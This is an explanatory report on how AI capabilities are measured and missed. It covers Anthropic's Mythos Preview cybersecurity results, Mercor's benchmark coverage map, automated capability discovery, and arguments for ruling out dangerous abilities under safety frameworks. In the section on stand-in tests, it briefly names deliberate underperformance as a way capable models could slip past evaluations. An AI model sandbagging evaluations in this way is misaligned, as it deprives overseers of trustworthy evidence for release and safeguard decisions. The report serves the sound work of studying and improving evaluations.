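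The most consequential recent case is Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, which Anthropic published on 7 April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) state that the company did not explicitly train the model to hack. They attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, and say that the same improvements that make the model better at fixing flaws also make it better at exploiting them. This is plausible, but they describe no experiment that separates these causes.

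Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. A month earlier, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

Hacking ability was already being tested before Mythos Preview. Anthropic had its own tests, and AISI had tracked the ability since 2023 and had already seen rapid improvement. But Anthropic did not deliberately train Mythos Preview to hack, and the ability grew faster than the last results suggested.

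In another of Anthropic's tests, the size of the jump between models depends heavily on the scoring. The company ran its models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failure they could cause in a program on a five-level severity scale. Opus 4.6 reached the two lowest levels roughly 250 to 275 times and the third level once. Mythos Preview reached the two lowest levels 595 times, slightly more than double, and the highest level ten times. The ability seems new if only the highest level is counted.

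Case reports like these show that such surprises happen, but not how often. Someone who tries fifty unusual tasks with a new model and finds nothing unexpected has no reason to write about it, so the published cases are nearly all successes. Researchers could make a rough estimate for an older model, such as one from 2023, by listing everything people now know it can do and checking how much of that the developer had reported at release. The estimate would still miss any abilities that nobody has found yet.

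### How much work do benchmarks cover?

Untested tasks are easier to count than untested capabilities. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, which was online by October 2026, compares 29 benchmarks with the US Department of Labor's list of 923 occupations and the 18,797 tasks that people in them do. A language model matched each benchmark question to the tasks it resembled, and a task counted as covered if at least five questions matched it. Only 924 tasks, about 5% of the total, were covered, and they belonged to 208 occupations.

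| Job family | Occupations with at least one covered task |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Legal | 5 of 7 |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 |
| Office and administration | 21 of 51 |
| Management | 21 of 56 |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

Mercor has a commercial interest in this result. It sells evaluations and training services to AI developers and other companies, and it benefits if they conclude that existing tests leave large gaps. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), by Mercor's chief executive, announced $750 million of new investment to expand that business. Some of the 29 benchmarks are also Mercor's own.

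Mercor is fairly open about the map's limits. It chose benchmarks in which a model does a piece of work rather than answering questions about it, left out those that the best models had nearly mastered, and capped the number per job family. All three choices lower the number of benchmarks counted. Ordinary medical exams don't qualify, for example, so the healthcare figure doesn't include every test of models on medicine. Mercor also acknowledges that any incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look worse than it is, and that it can't say by how much.

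Mercor claims that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that the benchmarks cover little or not at all. Those hours include physical work such as roofing, which offers little to test a language model on. Comparing similar office jobs is more useful. The benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but hardly cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, although AI could affect all three jobs to a similar degree.

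In other respects the map's criteria are lenient. A whole occupation counts if just one of its tasks is covered, and each task is tested with only five questions. A model that does a task correctly 80% of the time would get all five right about a third of the time.

*Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, an article about a separate study, reports a similar imbalance. The agent benchmarks in that study contained 8,622 examples of computing and mathematical work, 3,186 of office and administrative work, and 676 of management. That is about 1,660 examples per million Americans in computing jobs, 175 per million in office jobs and 61 per million in management. *AI Agents for Human Work*, a research project that also maps benchmarks onto jobs, concludes that benchmarks concentrate on programming, while 92.4% of employment is in other fields.

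A list of occupations is also an incomplete guide to what models might be able to do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* argues that the Department of Labor's list, which predates language models, is too coarse for new kinds of work such as research at a leading AI company. An ability that no person has, or that nobody would pay for, can't appear on the list.

### Searching without a fixed list

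Testers can explore what a model can do instead of adding tests one at a time. Anthropic turned to expert probing when Mythos Preview neared the maximum score on its existing security tests. A small team of researchers spent several weeks using the model to see what flaws it could find in real software. Carlini and colleagues point out that a previously unknown flaw can't have been in the training data, so finding one is stronger evidence of capability than reproducing a known one. The model found thousands of such flaws that it rated as serious, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Outside experts checked 198 of its reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

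Carlini and colleagues explain that they concentrated on flaws in how programs use memory because these flaws occur in important software and are easy to verify, and because the team had a lot of experience with them. The choice was sensible, but it means that the results provide less evidence about the model's skill with other kinds of flaw, and none about abilities unrelated to security.

Lu and colleagues tried to search more widely by having a model do the exploring. Their method, Automated Capability Discovery, uses one model as the "scientist" and another (or a second copy of the same one) as the "subject":

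1. The scientist sees a sample of the tasks found so far, beginning with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
2. It invents a new type of task and writes a program that sets the questions and scores the answers. If no program can score them, GPT-4o acts as the judge.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it if it isn't interestingly different.
4. The subject attempts the task several times. The software records a capability if it consistently succeeds and a weakness if it consistently fails.

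With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks at about 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle, a new variant that the researchers couldn't find online. Asked to make three simple edits to a sentence, it reversed and capitalised the words but didn't replace "dog" with "cat".

People recruited online judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scoring; agreement was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The scoring was slightly too lenient, and agreement was lower on tasks that people found very difficult. An unexpected new ability is most likely to matter on these difficult tasks, and the people checking them may have been wrong.

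One of the paper's examples shows how this can go wrong. It presents GPT-4o's description of a solid object, based on three views, as a surprising success in spatial reasoning. Read literally, however, the front view is 7 units tall (a square of 4 with a triangle of 3 on top) and the side view is 5, so no object fits both. GPT-4o described a pyramid 3 units tall and a total height of 5, and didn't mention the contradiction. A person checking the arithmetic would probably have rejected the question.

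The number of tasks also doesn't tell us the number of abilities, since a hundred puzzles might all need the same skill. The study does show that the search was far from finished. About 27% of all proposals passed the novelty check, and around 20% still did after 5,000 rounds.

Running the search again with the same scientist model gave a similar collection of tasks, but changing the scientist gave a different one. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the scientist, it invented 2,873 tasks for GPT-4o. They covered many of the same subjects and added odder ones, such as a language for a species that navigates by echo. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientists.

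This helps only as far as the scientists differ. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching two samples and counting the fish caught both times, and testers could estimate the number of abilities in a similar way. If two searchers each found 100 abilities and 50 were the same, the estimated total would be 100 × 100 / 50 = 200. Together they would have found 150, leaving 50 undiscovered. But the formula works only if the searches are independent. Models trained on similar text tend to propose the same tasks, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. In the extreme case, two searchers that found exactly the same 100 abilities would produce an estimate of 100, however many abilities both had missed.

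The study also used only single text prompts, so it couldn't have found an ability that needs tools and many steps, such as hacking into a network. Lu and colleagues recommend the method as an addition to existing tests, not a replacement.

### Ruling out a dangerous ability

Missing an ability is most serious when a developer has to claim that the model lacks it. Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. To release a model without those safeguards, a company needs evidence that the model hasn't reached that level. Developers usually can't test the dangerous act itself, so they test substitute tasks. They then argue that any model capable of the dangerous act would pass the substitute task, so a model that fails it isn't capable of the act.

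The strength of the argument depends on the slip rate, which is the share of capable models that would fail the stand-in. Many things can raise it, from a short token budget to deliberate underperformance. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has the ability, and that 70% of models without it would fail the stand-in. If only 5% of capable models would fail, a failure lowers the developer's estimate from 10% to 0.8%. If half of them would fail, the estimate falls only to about 7%, which hardly justifies a release that the developer would otherwise have thought too risky.

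A good stand-in for this purpose is therefore easier than the real task and requires nothing that the real task doesn't. The drawback is that models soon pass it. A pass doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but it leaves the developer without an argument that it is safe. For example, when models did badly on written biology questions, it was reasonable to doubt that they could help a beginner in a laboratory. Models now outperform experts on those questions, so only trials with real beginners can show whether they help, and the 2025 trial was too small to settle this.

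Developers can set the alarm below the dangerous level, which leaves a margin for progress and for better elicitation by outsiders. All-or-nothing scoring can make this margin look safer than it is. Suppose a ten-stage attack becomes a serious concern once a model completes it half of the time, and the developer sets the alarm at 20%. If the stages are equally hard and independent, a model gets from 20% to 50% overall by raising its accuracy per stage from 85% to 93%. A model with 80% per stage would complete the attack 11% of the time and not set off the alarm, while a successor with 95% would complete it 60% of the time. The step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview shows that a single new model can make a jump like this. Setting the margin on accuracy per stage would give earlier warning, and so would retesting during training.

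A developer can also act on a forecast instead of waiting for a test result. Anthropic did this in November 2026 for a threshold in its safety policy that concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. In an earlier version of its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic said in an amendment of 10 November that it had now met the threshold. Anthropic stated that it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models.

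The day before, its report on the newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had said that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible, because the report assessed only Mythos 5.2, while the amendment also accounted for the progress Anthropic expects to make.

Acting on a forecast makes sense if safeguards take time to prepare and introducing them too late is worse than introducing them too early. It also removes the need to prove that a particular model lacks the ability. But outsiders can't check a forecast as they could check a score, unless the company publishes the trend behind it and its prediction for the next model. A forecast also can't help with an ability that nobody has thought to measure, because there is no trend to extend.
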